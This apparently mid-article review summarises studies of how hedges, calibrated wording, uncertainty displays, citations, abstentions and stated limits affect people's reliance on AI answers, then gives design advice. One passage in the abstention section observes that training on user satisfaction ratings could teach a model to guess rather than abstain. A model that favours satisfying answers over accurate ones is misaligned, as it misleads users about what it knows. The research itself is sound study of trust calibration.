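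*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing no gain in accuracy, which conflicts with Kim and colleagues' own summary. The paper's own experiment shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which answers are hedged. In its puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and describes each piece to an AI system, which picks from 24 similar pieces that the person cannot see. In recordings of this task, GPT-4.1 often picked the wrong piece and replied too vaguely for its partner to notice the mistake.

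The researchers asked 210 participants to take the partner's place. Participants read a recorded conversation up to one of the model's replies, then chose to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The model was right on only about 36% of the moves. Each participant saw one of five versions.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Acceptance gap |
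|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Reply with an exact description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves and no right ones | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own estimate was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 points |
| Original reply and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.7 points |

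Hedges that appeared only on wrong moves helped participants about as much as seeing the board did. But the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges, which no real product can do.

In the more realistic version, a hedge appeared when the model spread its estimate widely over the available pieces. Of the moves with a hedge, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so placing the hedges at random would have worked nearly as well. Participants still heeded them, accepting 49% of the right moves that had a hedge, while participants who saw the same moves without hedges accepted 87%. Those who saw hedges also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had none (62%, compared with 56% in the other group), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

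These last differences could be due to chance, so the study does not prove that the model's own hedges were worse than a description alone, but those hedges clearly helped less than correctly placed ones. The participants were also judging recordings, and might have been more careful if a wrong move had spoiled their own puzzle.

### Matching words to measured accuracy

A developer can try to match a model's hedges to how often its answers are right, which researchers call linguistic calibration. If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, about 70 of every 100 answers with that word should be right. Models do not reliably do this unaided. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), phrases such as "I think" often do not reflect a model's internal confidence.

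Yeh and colleagues correct the wording after the model has answered. Their method has four steps:

1. Software estimates the model's confidence. In the version that worked best, it draws 20 answers and counts how many share the most common meaning. If 15 do, the confidence μ is 75%.
2. It converts this figure using labelled questions and a formula called Platt scaling, μ′ = σ(w × logit(μ) + b). Here logit(μ) is ln(μ/(1 − μ)), σ reverses that operation, and the software chooses w and b to fit the labelled answers. If answers with 75% agreement are right only 55% of the time, the formula should lower 75% to about 55%.
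3. It looks for hedging phrases that express the new figure. To build the list of phrases, the researchers had three small language models rate how confident each phrase sounded in a range of sentences. The list records the spread of the ratings as well as their average, because readers interpret the same phrase differently.
4. Another model rewrites the answer, guided by the five phrases that match best.

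Across five open models, this cut the calibration error of the wording by 50% on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (reading questions) and 45% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Just asking the models to hedge when uncertain usually changed little. The readers in this test were also language models. Their ratings of common phrases matched people's fairly well (rank correlation 0.85), but the test did not measure whether people relied on the rewritten answers more appropriately.

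Discrimination improved less. The table shows the AUROC of the confidence score from repeated answers and of the confidence that the model readers perceived in the wording.

| Question set | Confidence score | Original wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Rewriting transferred much of the score's information into the words, but it could not add any. The software chooses the hedge from the score alone, so, like a threshold, it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same score. Some information may also be lost when several scores lead to the same phrase. (The TruthfulQA result is slightly above the score's own AUROC, but the difference is smaller than the variation between models, and the rewritten answers may keep useful traces of the original wording.)

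When every answer has the same confidence, linguistic calibration gives them all the same hedge, which may be honest but, like a blanket warning, doesn't help users decide which answers to rely on. If a model repeats the same error in all 20 sampled answers, the method gives that error its most confident phrasing.

When Poelitz and colleagues added puzzle pieces that resembled the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. The models often settled on one wrong piece instead of spreading their estimates over the similar ones, so a hedge based on those estimates would not have flagged many of the new errors.

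### Giving users something to check

The exact description in the puzzle experiment avoided this limit because it did not depend on a confidence score. Participants could see which piece the model had picked and compare it with the piece they wanted. This cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged. Users can make such a comparison whenever they have information the model lacks, such as what a client said or what a patient is allergic to.

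More detail about the model's uncertainty is less reliably useful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or words shaded by the probability the model had assigned to each.

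| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display widened the gap between how often users accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, and none improved accuracy. Shading individual words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers.

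People checked less when they saw the diagram. They clicked links on 32% of the questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who were shown no uncertainty information. Another analysis in the paper gives lower click rates for the diagram group, so the size of the drop in clicks is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will treat such a display as a substitute for outside evidence.

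But searching less may be an improvement if the diagram saves people effort without adding errors. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions where the answer was wrong but only 16% where it was right, so most of the searches they skipped seem to have been on right answers. They also ended up about as accurate as people who searched more.

The single score did not significantly change how often people agreed with the model, whereas first-person hedges did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a sentence is harder to ignore than a bar on a chart. Participants in the newer study were also sceptical from the start, and many said they had seen AI make mistakes before. The scores were often overconfident, so the study cannot show what accurate scores would do. Nor can it isolate the effect of finer detail, because the three displays used different ways of estimating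 uncertainty.

Citations give people something to check, but they can also reassure people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to type in ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were relevant web pages; for others, they were random links from previous participants' questions.

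People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though they gave higher ratings when the links were relevant. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, since the number of citations explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings, based on the published test statistics.

Participants used the mouse to check the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. On the rest, citations could affect trust only by being there. Trust was lower when participants checked, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Even the relevant links did not necessarily support the answers, because the software searched for them after ChatGPT wrote the answers. The study measured trust, not decisions, so it does not show how many wrong answers people accepted because of the citations.

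### Abstentions and stated limits

Abstention is a much clearer warning than a hedge, but people dislike it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 general questions each, with responses from an AI system that abstained on none, two or four of them. Half of the answers it gave were false. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but found the false answers more satisfying than abstentions. A developer who trains a model on such satisfaction ratings could therefore teach it to guess rather than abstain.

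Giving a reason for abstaining, such as a lack of relevant information, helped when abstentions were rare. When the system abstained in two of 18 responses, giving a reason raised participants' satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it abstained in four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Participants' overall opinion of the system hardly depended on how often it abstained, although those who most disliked uncertainty preferred the version that always answered.

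When the system sometimes abstained, people did not rate the answers it did give as more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users do not see abstention as a sign that a system is selective about what it answers. But the system in this experiment was not selective. Half of the answers it gave were false in every version, so participants were right not to trust them more. A good confidence filter would reduce the share of errors among the answers given, and users might learn to recognise that with experience.

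Describing a system's weaknesses in advance also has limited effects. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that looks for skin cancer in images, not a language model. The 418 participants, all in Britain, each received one of five introductions and then judged 15 of the program's predictions. One introduction showed that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the prediction. Compared with an introduction without examples, it affected ratings of individual predictions, but once the researchers accounted for differences such as how readily people trusted AI to begin with, it did not affect trust in the system as a whole.

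Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases a participant saw explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the program's measured performance, while the introduction added about 3%. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of experience. The program performed better on some sets than on others, so a person who rated every prediction at 70% would be close to its performance on one set and far from it on another without having learned anything. The cases explained 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction added 5.4%.

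Participants' judgement also did not improve over the 15 cases. They had little chance to learn, because only the researchers knew which predictions were right. Users' judgement might improve if a system later showed them which of its answers were wrong, but this experiment did not test that.

### What to show in practice

For low-stakes questions, such as when a film came out, a system can reasonably add a short first-person hedge to its least certain answers. A labelled guess also seems better than no answer when an error would do little harm, though none of these experiments compared the two directly. The developer should first test the confidence score on questions with known answers. If 10% of all answers are wrong, the error rate among hedged answers should be well above 10%. If it isn't, the hedges will mostly discourage people from trusting right answers, and a precise answer without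 a hedge is better.

Professionals who can check an answer need to see exactly what it claims and what supports it. A legal research system could show the relevant passage of a judgment beside each claim, so that a lawyer can compare them without opening another document. The puzzle results support this approach only indirectly. Since people may trust a citation without opening it, the system should first check that the passage supports the claim. A score for each claim could then help the lawyer decide which to check first. To test the design, the firm can give staff a mix of answers it knows to be right or wrong and measure the acceptance gap.

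Signals of doubt are least useful to people who cannot check the system's answers. In an earlier experiment that Poelitz and colleagues describe, people followed an AI system's confident recommendations more often than its uncertain ones but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system. Access to a search engine does not always help. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' study reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the two-choice questions right, no better than guessing.

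For these users, the system should withhold an answer when its confidence falls below a threshold tested on similar questions, and refer the user to someone who can check. It should explain why it is abstaining and give the measured error rate of the answers it does provide, since users may not infer that rate from its abstentions. If a patient asks for a drug dose and the system's confidence is too low, it should refer the patient to a pharmacist instead of giving a dose qualified with "probably".
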